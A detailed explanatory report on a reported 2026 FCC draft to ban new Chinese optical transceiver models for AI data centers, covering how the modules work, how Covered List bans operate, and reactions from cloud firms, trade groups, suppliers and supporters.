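# Industry reaction to the proposed US ban on Chinese optical transceivers for AI data centers

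## What the FCC is reported to be drafting

In August 2026, Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. An optical transceiver, also called an optical module, is a plug-in device that converts between electrical signals and the light carried by fiber-optic cables. AI data centers use them to connect servers and switches. Chinese companies hold two-thirds of the world market, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research, cited in a later Reuters story, *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (AsiaOne, 2026).

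The FCC has not published a draft or discussed one in public. Accounts of the ban come from unnamed sources and from companies that oppose it. The FCC's actions against foreign drones, routers, robots and power inverters between December 2025 and July 2026 are the best guide to how the ban would work, because the agency used the same legal process each time.

### How an optical transceiver works

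Inside a server, data travels as voltages on copper. Copper weakens fast signals, so at the speeds of a current AI network, a plain copper cable reaches only two or three meters, roughly enough to link machines in one rack. Light in a glass fiber crosses a whole building with little loss, so longer links use fiber, with a transceiver at each end.

Each module sends and receives data at the same time. To send, a server or switch passes an electrical signal into the module. The circuit board distorts the signal on the way, so a specialized chip called a digital signal processor (DSP) cleans it and restores its timing. The module then varies the brightness of a laser's light to match the signal. Current high-speed modules use four levels of brightness instead of on and off, so each pulse carries two bits, and about 50 billion pulses a second carry 100 gigabits. At the other end of the fiber,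 a photodetector turns the light into a faint electric current, and an amplifier strengthens it. The receiving module's DSP identifies which of the four levels each pulse represents, and the data passes into the next machine as an electrical signal.

These parts come from several countries. American firms such as Marvell and Broadcom supply many of the DSPs, according to *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* in the Chinese semiconductor publication 半导体产业纵横. The optical components research firm Cignal AI says most high-end lasers come from outside China. Chinese companies are strongest in building the finished module, specifically in packaging, integration, manufacturing yield and cost, according to *美国拟禁止进口中国新款光模块，影响几何？* in the business magazine Caijing (财经, 2026).

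AI clusters need so many transceivers because thousands of processors work on one model and constantly exchange results. Any processor must be able to reach any other at full speed, which takes several layers of switches. In a network with three layers of switches and no bottlenecks, each processor accounts for about three links: one to the first layer, one from there to the second, and one from the second to the third. If all three links use fiber, with a transceiver at each end, that makes about six transceivers per processor, or 600,000 for a cluster of 100,000 processors. Real designs differ, and the shortest links often use copper, but this rough estimate makes it plausible that some data centers need millions, as Reuters reported.

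The industry names each generation of transceiver for the data it carries per second. An 800G module carries 800 gigabits, usually as eight parallel lanes of 100 gigabits each. A 1.6T module carries 1.6 terabits, usually by doubling the speed of each lane, and 3.2T doubles the total again. According to Caijing, 800G modules already have FCC approval and ship to American customers in volume. Cignal AI says 1.6T is still at an early stage, with many revisions to come, and expects 3.2T to enter production in 2028.

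A ban that covered only new models would have little effect on the 800G trade at first, provided the FCC did not count revisions of old modules as new models. The effect would grow each year as buyers moved to faster hardware. Officials are also reportedly considering a ban that would cover only modules of 3.2T and faster, which would delay most of the effect until 2028 or later.

### How an FCC ban works

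The FCC's power over this hardware comes from its rules on radio interference. Devices with digital circuitry give off radio-frequency energy, and most need an FCC approval, called an equipment authorization, before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. In *Tip of the Spear* (2026), Goel, Inman and colleagues at the law firm Holland & Knight describe how the administration has turned this technical check into a control over much of the technology market. It does so through the Covered List, the FCC's list of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable national security risk. Equipment on the list cannot get a new authorization, so new models cannot lawfully enter the country.

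Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the FCC can add equipment to the list only after a national security determination made elsewhere in government. That determination can come from an executive-branch interagency body with security expertise, the Commerce Department, an act of Congress, or a national security agency, according to the law firm White & Case in *US Federal Communications Commission prohibits new foreign-made power inverters and mobile robots*. The FCC must then list the equipment without reassessing the threat. White House and security officials would therefore largely decide whether to list transceivers, even though press reports call it an FCC ban.

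The FCC can also add products to the list very quickly. On July 27, 2026, an interagency body convened by the White House sent the FCC two determinations, one on foreign-made power inverters and one on mobile robots. An FCC bureau added both categories to the list the next day. The FCC (2026) explained in its public notice that anyone applying for an authorization must certify that the product is not covered. Goel and colleagues say that a listing usually follows its determination by one business day, and warn companies not to count on advance notice.

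In a fact sheet on the robots and inverters, the FCC (2026) said that after a listing, companies could keep importing and selling models it had already authorized, and owners could keep using devices they had bought. If a transceiver ban followed the same terms, data center operators could keep using their installed modules and buying Chinese models that were already approved. Press accounts of the draft describe it that way.

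That protection has limits. Any new model or variant of an approved device needs a new authorization, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), although the FCC has waived the requirement for some modifications. The agency can also bar further import and marketing of approved models, though not their use, under a procedure it adopted in October 2025. On June 26, 2026, it applied the procedure to equipment added to the Covered List in 2024 or earlier. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described the step in *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) as closing a loophole for older Chinese models. Three weeks later the FCC proposed similar treatment for certain drones, about seven months after it had listed them. An operator planning to buy approved Chinese transceivers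 for several years would have to consider that the FCC could bar their import too.

A manufacturer can seek an exemption, called a conditional approval. For the recent product categories, the Department of War or, in most cases, the Department of Homeland Security can find that a particular device or class of devices does not pose the risk. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), applicants must disclose their full supply chain and submit a detailed plan for moving production to the United States. The government has approved routers this way almost every month since April 2026. Arnold & Porter expects the same option for transceivers, but the criteria and timetable are not yet public.

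### How the plan emerged

The Commerce Department had earlier prepared import restrictions, including one on Chinese data center equipment, but shelved them after the United States and China reached a trade truce in October 2025. The administration had also exempted optical transceivers from its 2025 tariffs. In *光被禁，雷声大雨点小？*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, Duan (段, 2026) attributes the exemption to heavy lobbying by cloud companies but gives no evidence. Cignal AI cited both decisions as reasons to doubt that the new measure would survive.

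Commerce has its own powers to restrict foreign technology on security grounds. But by April 2026 the administration had begun to use the FCC's Covered List instead, according to *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026), a commentary on the router ban by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The reported transceiver draft fits that pattern. It may be the Commerce plan taken up by the FCC, though the reporting does not establish a direct link between the two.

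In June 2026 the Pentagon added Zhongji Innolight, the world's largest maker of optical modules, to its 1260H list of companies it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The list is named after the section of a 2021 defense act that requires it. Being on the 1260H list does not block a company's imports, and the list is separate from the FCC's Covered List. The Covered List that the FCC published on July 28 included neither Innolight nor transceivers as a category.

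The draft became public on August 4. Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) cited four people familiar with the matter, who said officials wanted to keep Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service at American data centers. Officials hoped to publish the ban before the end of the year, when it would take effect, but the sources stressed that the FCC could still change or shelve it. POLITICO's *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) gave a similar account the same day, including the likely use of the Covered List, based on three industry officials. This account was slightly more tentative, saying the administration was "weighing whether" to bar the imports. The sources for both stories were anonymous and may overlap, so POLITICO's story supports the Reuters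 report but is not fully independent of it.

Duan describes posts in China that presented the draft as a ban already in force. Innolight told a caller on August 5 that it had checked and that the FCC had issued no such restriction, according to *中际旭创回应“美国光模块禁令”影响*, a brief item from the technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体).

A separate FCC rule, adopted in July against what the agency calls the "component part loophole", added to the confusion. According to the FCC, it prohibits authorization of devices that incorporate logic-bearing hardware, such as processing chips, from companies named on the Covered List. In *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers*, a report for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, Li (2026) sees new compliance risks in the rule for transceiver makers. The rule does not bar Chinese transceivers as such, but a module with a chip from Huawei,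 which has been on the list since 2021, would be an obvious problem. When the rule was due for official publication in September, 半导体产业纵横 treated it as the outcome of the August scare and noted with relief that the big Chinese module makers were not on the restricted list. The same article said the FCC had brought transceivers under the Covered List on July 22, but the FCC's own list of July 28 contradicts this.

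Opposition in Washington formed quickly. The Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade group, wrote to the FCC on August 13 asking it not to list transceivers. Within weeks of the Reuters report, Microsoft and a few other firms met White House officials, though the meeting did not become public until November 10–11, when Reuters reported on the lobbying. In September, a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a narrower bill that would keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive federal systems.

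### Where the measure stands

As of December 6, 2026, the ban was still a reported draft, with no public sign that the FCC had added transceivers to the Covered List. The November Reuters story is the last detailed account of the draft's status. At that point the FCC had not addressed the matter publicly, and neither it nor the White House answered Reuters' request for comment. Two of the story's sources said officials were considering the 3.2T threshold, which suggests that officials were still working on the draft and had not settled its scope.

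Later but much weaker evidence comes from a Chinese retail-investor forum, where the user chen陳小群 (2026) posted on November 17 what appears to be the translated opening sentence of a Reuters report from that day. According to the post, the FCC is pressing ahead with the ban on new Chinese models despite objections from Amazon, Google, Meta and other American technology companies. The post gives neither a date for the ban nor any terms.

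If officials are still following the timetable Reuters described in August, they have less than four weeks left to publish. The lack of visible preparation is weak evidence of a delay, since the FCC listed robots and inverters one day after it received the determinations.

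## What cloud companies and trade groups told the government

The cloud companies that buy optical transceivers argued against the reported ban in private, and accounts of what they said come from unnamed sources. The main public opponent is the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). ITI and the cloud companies broadly argue that AI data centers cannot run without transceivers, that Chinese manufacturers supply most of them, and that other manufacturers could not fill the gap quickly. Other trade groups have criticized the FCC's wider use of the Covered List in 2026, but their public statements on it did not mention transceivers.

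### Early worries about scope

The first industry reaction appeared in a POLITICO report on August 4. Three industry officials who knew about the administration's internal deliberations, speaking anonymously, said they were anxious about the scope of a possible import ban. That is a more limited complaint than opposition to any ban. A cloud company might cope with losing one or two Chinese suppliers, but a ban on every module with a Chinese part inside could also affect its American suppliers.

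A vendor described the same uncertainty in *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*, a September article in the telecommunications trade publication Fierce Network. Companies did not know whether the ban would cover only finished modules or also the lasers and other components inside them, and the vendor said the impact "ranges pretty wildly" depending on the answer.

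The FCC had just given companies a reason to worry about definitions. On July 28 it listed foreign-made power inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the FCC's definition was broad enough to cover many other kinds of power equipment that posed no unacceptable risk. On August 20, just over three weeks later, the agency narrowed the definition to inverters that work with the utility grid and can communicate remotely. A similar mistake with transceivers could leave data center builders unsure for weeks about which parts they could order, although the inverter case suggests that the FCC would fix an overly broad definition fairly quickly.

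*The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a shift from listing specific high-risk suppliers to listing entire categories of foreign-produced technology. Scope matters more now because a buyer can easily check whether a supplier is named, but applying a category requires knowing how officials define the product and what they count as foreign production. Listings also come so quickly that companies get little chance to point out errors in advance, which may be why they began lobbying against a measure that the government had not published.

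### ITI's letter and the argument about idle chips

ITI represents 80 technology companies. Its president, Oxman (2026), told a House subcommittee in April that these companies, whose businesses include data centers, were investing billions of dollars in the United States. On August 13, nine days after the first Reuters report, ITI wrote to the FCC asking it to "refrain from adding optical transceivers" to its list, citing the "potential effects that supply disruptions could have" on data center construction and American leadership in AI.

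ITI went further than the concerns about scope and asked the FCC not to list transceivers at all. In the passages Reuters quoted, ITI argued only from the consequences for supply and did not dispute that Chinese modules could pose a security risk.

The FCC could not grant this request after receiving a valid security determination. The letter could have more influence earlier, while officials are still deciding whether to make a determination and how to word it.

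John Miller, ITI's general counsel and executive vice president of policy, gave the fullest public version of the argument in the November 11 Reuters story on AsiaOne. He said many cloud companies had already bought the AI chips for their new data centers. Without transceivers to connect them, he said, those chips "literally could just sit there waiting around un-utilized". He said a ban "threatens to arguably grind" the data center rollout to a halt.

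The argument is strong because a missing module can idle equipment that costs far more than the module. A processor with no network connection cannot work with the others on a large model. By the earlier rough estimate, a cluster of 100,000 processors needs 600,000 modules. A builder who could get only 90 percent of them would be 60,000 short, enough to leave about 10,000 processors unconnected. The builder could instead connect every processor and leave out some links between the upper layers of switches, but then processors would spend more time waiting for data. Either way, the company would have paid for computing power it could not use, and AI chips lose value quickly as faster ones come out.

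Reuters cited a report in which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, concluded that two American competitors, Coherent and Lumentum, are too small to take the place of the Chinese suppliers. If the report is right, buying from American manufacturers would not solve the problem soon, because any chips that depended on their extra output would have to wait while they expanded.

The number of idle chips would depend on how many modules the ban took off the market. Press accounts of the draft suggest that companies could keep buying Chinese models the FCC had already approved. If so, they could still connect many of their chips with 800G modules. Miller's argument is more convincing for later hardware that needs new models, and it would also be more convincing if the FCC barred imports of approved ones.

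### The White House meeting

Microsoft and several other companies raised their concerns with the White House within weeks of the August report. Two of Reuters' sources said the companies met officials from the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. These officials were probably better placed than the FCC to stop the measure, since the White House and the security agencies would largely decide whether to list transceivers.

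Reuters' first report of the meeting named only Microsoft. On November 17, a second Reuters story, *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (AsiaOne, 2026), added Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco. The second story appears to be the source of the translated sentence on the Chinese investor forum. The opposition thus included the main American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft), as well as CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, and Cisco, which sells networking equipment.

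A shortage of transceivers would add to the construction delays that cloud companies already fear as public opposition to data centers grows over energy costs and water use. Microsoft alone has 35 data centers under construction in the United States and another 134 planned, according to figures that Reuters cited from Cleanview, a firm that tracks such projects.

According to Reuters' sources, the companies and trade groups argued that a ban could irreparably damage the American lead over China in AI. The administration also wants to preserve that lead. Officials want to protect American data centers from Chinese interference, and the companies replied that slower construction would itself help China. Chinese AI companies could presumably keep buying modules from Innolight and its Chinese competitors while American companies looked for other suppliers.

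The executives also told officials that American companies could need up to a decade to comply with such a mandate, according to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters did not report how the executives arrived at the figure or what they meant by complying. A ban on new models would not require anyone to remove installed modules, so a company could comply immediately by not buying new Chinese models. The decade therefore probably refers to the time needed to build up enough supply from other sources, or to remove Chinese modules from data centers completely. In a finance article on the Reuters story, the Chinese news site ifeng interpreted it as the time needed to replace Chinese equipment.

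Under either reading, ten years is a long time for this industry. If the gap of roughly two years between 1.6T and 3.2T modules is typical, a decade would cover about five generations of hardware. The companies gave the figure as an upper limit, and they had an interest in making the task look hard. A supporter of the ban could also use the figure to argue that the United States should start replacing Chinese supply now.

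One of the sources said the companies had also raised the risk that China would retaliate by banning exports of indium phosphide, a semiconductor material used to make the lasers in many high-speed transceivers. The United States could then lose access to both new Chinese modules and a material American companies need to make substitutes. The companies most likely to gain from a US ban, such as Coherent and Lumentum, could be unable to fill the extra orders.

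This is probably the companies' strongest point, because it undercuts the main remedy for a shortage, expanding US production. But it depends on a prediction about what Beijing would do, and only one unnamed person described it to Reuters. The threat is plausible, since China has already restricted rare-earth exports during its trade dispute with the United States. Its embassy in Washington told Reuters that China would do "what is necessary" to defend its companies, but didn't say what that might involve.

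None of the companies has publicly confirmed this account of the meeting. Microsoft declined to comment for both Reuters stories, and Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco did not respond to requests for comment on the second. Reuters did not name Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, among the companies at the meeting. Neither story includes a statement from Nvidia about transceivers or quotes a data center operator on the record. Miller is the only named industry representative in either story who criticizes the ban, and he speaks for ITI rather than for any single company.

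The lobbying had raised doubts about whether the measure would go ahead, but three other people told Reuters that it was still moving forward as of mid-November. They cautioned that officials could shelve it if the mood in the administration changed. Reuters attributed some of the momentum to a controversy involving Nvidia that drew attention to the smuggling of AI chips to China and strengthened calls for a tougher policy. A White House official declined to discuss the lobbying but said the FCC's recent restrictions had brought billions of dollars of investment and thousands of jobs to American manufacturing.

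The companies may still get a delay if officials limit the ban to modules of 3.2T and faster. Morgan Stanley expects those modules to be widely installed in 2029, which would give buyers about three years to find other suppliers. Reuters noted that this threshold could avoid antagonizing American companies, but it did not report that the companies had asked for it or that the meeting had led officials to consider it.

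### Objections to the FCC's other listings

Trade groups were challenging the FCC's new approach before the transceiver draft became public. On May 20, eight of them wrote to FCC Chairman Brendan Carr about the agency's decision to list foreign-made consumer routers. The signatories included ITI, the National Retail Federation and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). They sent copies to the secretaries of war and homeland security, whose departments can grant exemptions, and to the president's national security adviser.

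The letter, *FCC Expansion of Covered List to Include Foreign-Made Routers* (CCIA, 2026), argued mainly that Congress had not meant the 2019 networks act to allow bans on "entire product categories without a clear foreign adversary nexus". By listing all foreign-made routers, the groups said, the FCC was treating allied countries as potential adversaries and American companies as security risks simply for manufacturing abroad.

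The groups warned that companies could not tell which foreign-made products the FCC would list next, though they did not mention transceivers. The agency listed robots and inverters ten weeks later, and news of the transceiver draft followed within days.

In July the dispute moved to the FCC's rule against the "component part loophole", drafted in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). On July 14, CCIA (2026) asked the agency to reconsider, mainly because of the burden on consumers, small businesses and online marketplaces. The FCC adopted the rule that month and asked for comments on further restrictions. According to Li, the emerging framework extends beyond chips and modules to software, firmware, design ownership and place of production.

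CCIA and INCOMPAS, a trade association for communications and AI infrastructure companies, responded in September. CCIA (2026) released a study of the rules' costs. Brian McMillan, CCIA's head of US policy, said the FCC should "target identifiable threats" instead of restricting products just because they came from abroad. INCOMPAS (2026) argued that broad or ambiguous rules could exclude trusted products and slow the construction of AI infrastructure. Neither group mentioned transceivers when it announced its filing.

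INCOMPAS's objections are still relevant to transceivers because its members build and operate data centers. It warned that companies applying for FCC approval could face liability for information they had no way to verify. Transceiver makers could have this problem because they buy lasers, processing chips and other parts from suppliers that have their own suppliers. INCOMPAS also wanted the FCC to keep its definition of "produced by" close to the security determination behind each listing. That definition could determine whether a transceiver ban covered modules that a Chinese company assembled in another country or that a Chinese factory made for an American brand.

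INCOMPAS also questioned the FCC's legal authority over components. Section 302(a) of the Communications Act lets the agency regulate devices that could cause radio interference, but INCOMPAS said this did not give it a general power to regulate where every component came from. The argument could limit rules about parts inside a transceiver, but it would be less useful against a listing of transceivers themselves, which would rest on the 2019 networks act. INCOMPAS supports the listing process in that act.

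The groups' wider principles therefore only partly support opponents of a transceiver ban. CCIA wants the FCC to focus on foreign adversaries, and a ban limited to Chinese modules would arguably do that. The objection about allied countries would apply only if the FCC listed all foreign-made transceivers, as it did with routers. The FCC could do that, since Morrison Foerster notes that the recent category listings apply on paper to every foreign country, although they are widely understood to target China. Opponents of a ban on Chinese modules alone would have to rely mainly on ITI and the cloud companies' argument about supply.

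In the May letter, the eight groups asked the FCC to explain which technical risk it was trying to address and which security criteria it used apart from the place of manufacture. This request would apply to either version. If the FCC answered it, a transceiver maker could try to fix a specific weakness, and a cloud company could test modules for that weakness before buying them. As of December 6, 2026, the FCC had published no such explanation for transceivers.

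## How equipment makers and component suppliers reacted

Cisco was the only networking equipment vendor that Reuters named among the companies lobbying against the reported ban. Other vendors objected anonymously. Two American manufacturers of optical modules told investors that they would benefit from import restrictions, but their executives did not endorse a ban. Several other suppliers could gain business but could also lose some, because Chinese modules use their chips and lasers.

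### Vendors' doubts about moving production

Fierce Network interviewed two unnamed networking vendors for its September article. One said a ban "would effectively halt progress at all in-U.S. buildouts", because nobody was making transceivers in the United States in any volume. The other expected a shortage that would either slow construction or make transceivers more expensive.

The milder forecast fits the reported draft better, since builders could apparently keep buying approved Chinese models. A ban limited to Chinese modules would also let them import from other companies' factories in Southeast Asia. The lack of American factories would nearly halt construction only if the FCC listed all foreign-made transceivers, as it did with routers, and also barred the models it had already approved.

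The vendors may have had a broad ban in mind, since they talked at length about how hard it would be to move production to the United States. A manufacturer would have to pay for new factories and train a large workforce, because much of the skilled labor in optics is in Southeast Asia. It would also have to find parts suppliers nearby or ship the parts in. The first vendor said supply chains were "basically optimized around production in Malaysia or China". Both thought that even a rushed operation would take two to three years to set up.

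Spending by Applied Optoelectronics (AOI), a Texas company that makes lasers and modules, indicates how much capital is involved. On its August earnings call, AOI reported $565.5 million of capital investment in the second quarter, nearly three times its revenue for the period, mostly to expand transceiver production (Applied Optoelectronics, 2026). Even after this expansion, the company expects to make only a little over half of its fastest modules in Texas by the end of 2027.

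The vendors also doubted that customers would pay for American production. According to the first vendor, customers expect American-made equipment to cost 5–7 percent more than Chinese equipment, while manufacturers expect a premium closer to 25 percent. The vendor warned that if customers refused to pay, "people are going to find ways around that".

The second vendor feared that the government would force companies to move production, making their equipment too expensive to compete. A ban would reduce this risk by keeping new Chinese models out of the American market. But if the ban covered only Chinese products, modules made in Texas would still have to compete with those from Thailand or Malaysia, and with Chinese modules abroad.

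Both vendors wanted incentives and opposed using tariffs to force production into the United States. The second vendor suggested copying the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.5 billion federal program whose recipients must buy certain network equipment made in the United States. The vendor said BEAD had worked because the Commerce Department asked manufacturers what they could feasibly build in the country, and because manufacturers knew customers would pay the higher price.

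BEAD is an imperfect model for AI data centers. The government could set conditions on broadband equipment because it was helping to pay for the networks, whereas cloud companies mostly build data centers with private money. An unnamed industry analyst suggested to Fierce Network that the government support manufacturers instead, as it did when the CHIPS Act helped the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expand in the United States. Such support would be easier to apply to transceivers because it could cover part of the extra cost of American production without requiring cloud companies to take federal money.

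The first vendor also worried that if hyperscalers bought up the limited supply of American-made equipment, broadband and wireless companies could go without because they have less purchasing power, as happened during the memory chip shortage. A shortage of one product can also reduce sales of another. AOI expected to lose $20–25 million in third-quarter sales of its older 100G modules because a customer could not get enough switches, which AOI blamed on the memory shortage.

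### American module makers

Applied Optoelectronics (AOI) held its earnings call on August 6, two days after the first Reuters report. Stefan Murry, its chief financial officer, called the report "somewhat speculative" and said it was too early to identify specific effects. But he said AOI was the largest domestic manufacturer of transceivers for AI, and that "anything that would heighten interest in that is good for us", according to a transcript of the call.

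Thompson Lin, AOI's founder and chief executive, said the company had already heard of the idea of a ban. Early feedback suggested that customers would give AOI a larger share of their orders, especially for modules made in the United States. The company was already discussing long-term agreements with three customers.

AOI could do little to meet this interest in the near term. Customers had booked all of its capacity through the second quarter of 2027, and Lin said the company might be able to add more from the third quarter. He estimated that demand exceeded what AOI could supply by 20–40 percent. The company makes its own lasers but was struggling to get enough DSPs and receiver amplifiers from suppliers.

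It was also at an early stage in making the faster modules that AI clusters need. Its 800G products brought in $12.8 million in the second quarter, about 12 percent of its data center revenue, although it expected nearly five times as much in the third.

Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, gave a similar answer on his company's call the following week. According to the transcript in Zhitong Finance's *Coherent (COHR.US) Q4 conference call*, he called the report speculative and said Coherent would of course benefit from such a measure. He added the company always wanted to win business on its technology and manufacturing.

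When an analyst asked whether Coherent could move transceiver manufacturing to the United States, Anderson said the company had more than 20 American plants and would gladly expand production there. However, his examples were plants that made components, such as lasers in Sherman, Texas, and he gave no date for assembling more modules in the country. He described Coherent as the largest American transceiver supplier, while AOI claims to be the largest domestic manufacturer. Both claims could be true if Coherent assembles most of its modules abroad.

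Coherent had also filled most of its order book for the fiscal year ending in June 2027. Anderson said the company had spare capacity to assemble and test transceivers but could not make indium phosphide lasers fast enough to use it. Cignal AI, however, considers assembly and testing the main constraint on replacing Chinese modules. Both could be true, because Coherent could have idle assembly lines while non-Chinese manufacturers as a group had far too few to replace Innolight and its Chinese competitors.

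Coherent's reliance on indium phosphide makes it vulnerable to the Chinese export ban that cloud companies reportedly warned about. Anderson said Coherent had secured the substrates, the wafers on which it makes its lasers, for an expansion running to the end of 2027. Lin said AOI also had enough until then, but three of the seven substrate suppliers he mentioned were in China. A contract with a Chinese supplier would offer little protection if Beijing retaliated by stopping exports, a possibility neither executive was discussing.

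Both companies spoke before Reuters reported that officials were considering a ban on only 3.2T and faster modules. Under that version, they would still face Chinese competition in 800G and 1.6T modules, the main products they are adding capacity for. But they would have more time to prepare for 3.2T, and AOI says it has designed its automated production lines to handle future generations.

### Why Cignal AI expects no early winners

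Cignal AI argues that no one would benefit from a ban in the short term. Cloud companies buy most of their modules from Chinese manufacturers, so they would face a large disruption. American firms such as Lumentum, Broadcom and Coherent already sell the most profitable components and, Cignal AI believes, do not want to manufacture modules. Contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet, Sanmina and Jabil could win orders, but only after investing heavily. They would also need confidence that the US government would not change the rules again six months later.

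Its description of American firms fits Lumentum better than Coherent. Lumentum once left the module business and returned only recently, by buying Cloud Light. Its components segment produced about two-thirds of its $3.0 billion revenue in the year to June, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn* (2026). But Coherent expects 800G and 1.6T transceivers to drive much of its growth. AOI, which Cignal AI considers too small to fill much of the gap, is also investing heavily in modules.

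These companies could also gain by charging more for the modules they already make, even before they increased output. Cignal AI expects a ban to raise prices. Existing orders and long-term agreements would limit the increase, but some American suppliers could still profit in the short term.

Component suppliers have more mixed interests. In a note cited in The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*, Counterpoint analyst Neil Shah pointed out that Chinese modules contain chips from Broadcom and Marvell, as well as lasers and optical chips from Lumentum and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. If other manufacturers built as many modules as the Chinese companies had, they would need similar parts and the suppliers would mainly change customers, but any shortfall in module production would reduce the suppliers' sales of chips and lasers.

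Investors initially expected American suppliers to gain. Shares in Coherent, Lumentum and Marvell rose 8–10 percent after the Reuters report, according to The Next Web, and AOI also rallied. Coherent's shares later fell about 15 percent after its August results, even though revenue and profit beat expectations. Barchart's *5 revealing analyst questions from Coherent’s Q2 earnings call* attributed the poor reception to caution about supply constraints and uncertainty in the industry.

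Suppliers in Taiwan could also gain or lose. Industry sources told DIGITIMES that Coherent and Lumentum would benefit most from a ban (Han, 2026, *US curbs on Chinese optical modules cloud Taiwan suppliers*). Both companies make their own continuous-wave lasers, which shine steadily while another part of the module encodes the data. A Taiwanese company that supplied laser parts to Chinese module makers might therefore lose those sales without winning equivalent orders from either company. Han expected some orders to move to Taiwanese suppliers but warned of near-term disruption.

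Fabrinet may already be making some of the investment that contract manufacturers would need. It expects to expand its potential capacity to support $12.5–14 billion in revenue, about three times its current level, according to a summary of its August results on the brokerage site Webull. It has plants in Thailand, China, Israel and the United States, so it could move work between countries, though a rule based on place of manufacture might exclude modules from its Chinese plant. New factory space alone would not be enough. Cignal AI notes that Fabrinet had already told investors that widespread shortages were keeping its shipments below demand.

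### Chinese manufacturers and their investors

Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16 percent on August 5, the day after the Reuters report, and Eoptolink's also dropped. Li (2026), in *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off*, put the sell-off at $19.1 billion and said suppliers were trying to calm investors.

Investors had good reason to worry about Innolight, which earned 61.7 percent of its revenue in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the Chinese business publication Caixin that The Next Web cited. Eoptolink earned 96 percent of its revenue from exports, although that figure includes sales to countries other than the United States.

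The companies said little about what they would do if the ban went ahead. Innolight said the FCC had issued no relevant document, which fits Reuters' account of an unpublished draft. Eoptolink said it was monitoring the situation and could not verify the report, and the Chinese optical component maker TFC said it was assessing the possible impact, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026).

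The Chinese brokerages CITIC and Guosheng were more reassuring. They argued that the United States would struggle to implement a ban because North American buyers depended on Chinese production, according to LongPort's *AAOI Earnings Soar, Lifting the Entire Optical Communications Sector*. The article also reported that financial institutions expected only a limited impact if the ban took effect.

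Dependence on Chinese modules gives American officials a reason to narrow or delay a ban, but they could still impose one. Cignal AI expects Innolight to be a leading maker of 3.2T modules, so even a ban limited to that generation could make it lose an important part of its future American business, though most of its current sales would be unaffected.

### Advice to stock up

On August 4, Schuman (2026) suggested in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, an article in the trade publication Network World, that it might be time for companies to stock up. He expected corporate technology departments to rush to buy transceivers before any restrictions took effect. Replacements would almost certainly cost more, but he thought the greater danger was that buyers might not find enough non-Chinese modules at any price.

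Aman Mahapatra, chief strategy officer of the consulting firm Tribeca Softtech, told Schuman that a ban was quite likely because the FCC "has run this exact playbook four times in eighteen months". He was referring to the listings of drones, routers, robots and inverters, which took about eight months, not eighteen. But none of those products was as important to building AI data centers as optical transceivers are.

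Schuman also warned that some non-Chinese suppliers use Chinese components. Depending on the rule's wording, a company that switched to an American brand might still have to investigate where the parts came from. Geopolitical analyst Irina Tsukerman told him that chief information officers would need to reconsider how they diversified their suppliers.

Companies have less reason to stock up if approved Chinese models stay on sale. Extra modules could still be useful as spares, or as protection if the FCC later barred those models too. But a company cannot stockpile 3.2T modules before manufacturers start making them, and modules it buys now may not suit the switches it installs in a few years.

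A rush to buy could also cause some of the shortage that buyers fear. Manufacturers were already struggling to meet demand in August, so large early orders would push up prices and leave fewer modules for other buyers. The broadband and wireless companies that the Fierce Network vendor worried about could then run short even if the FCC never published a ban.

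## The case for a ban, and whether the modules are a security risk

Supporters of the reported ban argue that a Chinese manufacturer could build or alter a transceiver so that it copied data, carried malware or cut a connection. They also argue that if American data centers cannot expand without Chinese modules, the Chinese government can threaten to withhold them, even if every module is harmless.

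Public statements often mix the two arguments, although they need different evidence. Proof that a module cannot be used for spying would rebut only the first.

### Who supports a ban

The August Reuters report on officials' fears of theft, malware and disruption mentioned no incident and no specific flaw in a Chinese module. It described the draft as part of a wider effort to keep Chinese technology out of advanced American industries before it becomes embedded in their supply chains.

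The story quoted one supporter by name, Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the Washington advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies. "Transceivers definitely pose a risk," he said, adding that the supply chain should be secure "from the get-go" as data center construction expands. He did not say which risk he meant. His point about timing supports both arguments, since operators who install more Chinese modules will have more to inspect or replace later.

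The House Select Committee on China, led by Republican John Moolenaar, urged the FCC to "move forward" in a social media post that Reuters quoted in its November story on AsiaOne. The committee named Innolight and wrote that a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies "should not be wiring America's data centres". The Pentagon lists companies for alleged military links, so Innolight's listing gives buyers a reason to distrust it but doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with its modules.

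Chinese law is another reason for distrust. It requires companies to report security flaws in their products to the government, according to Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity site that was discussing foreign-made routers. Chinese agencies could therefore learn about an accidental flaw in a module before American operators did and exploit it without the manufacturer's help.

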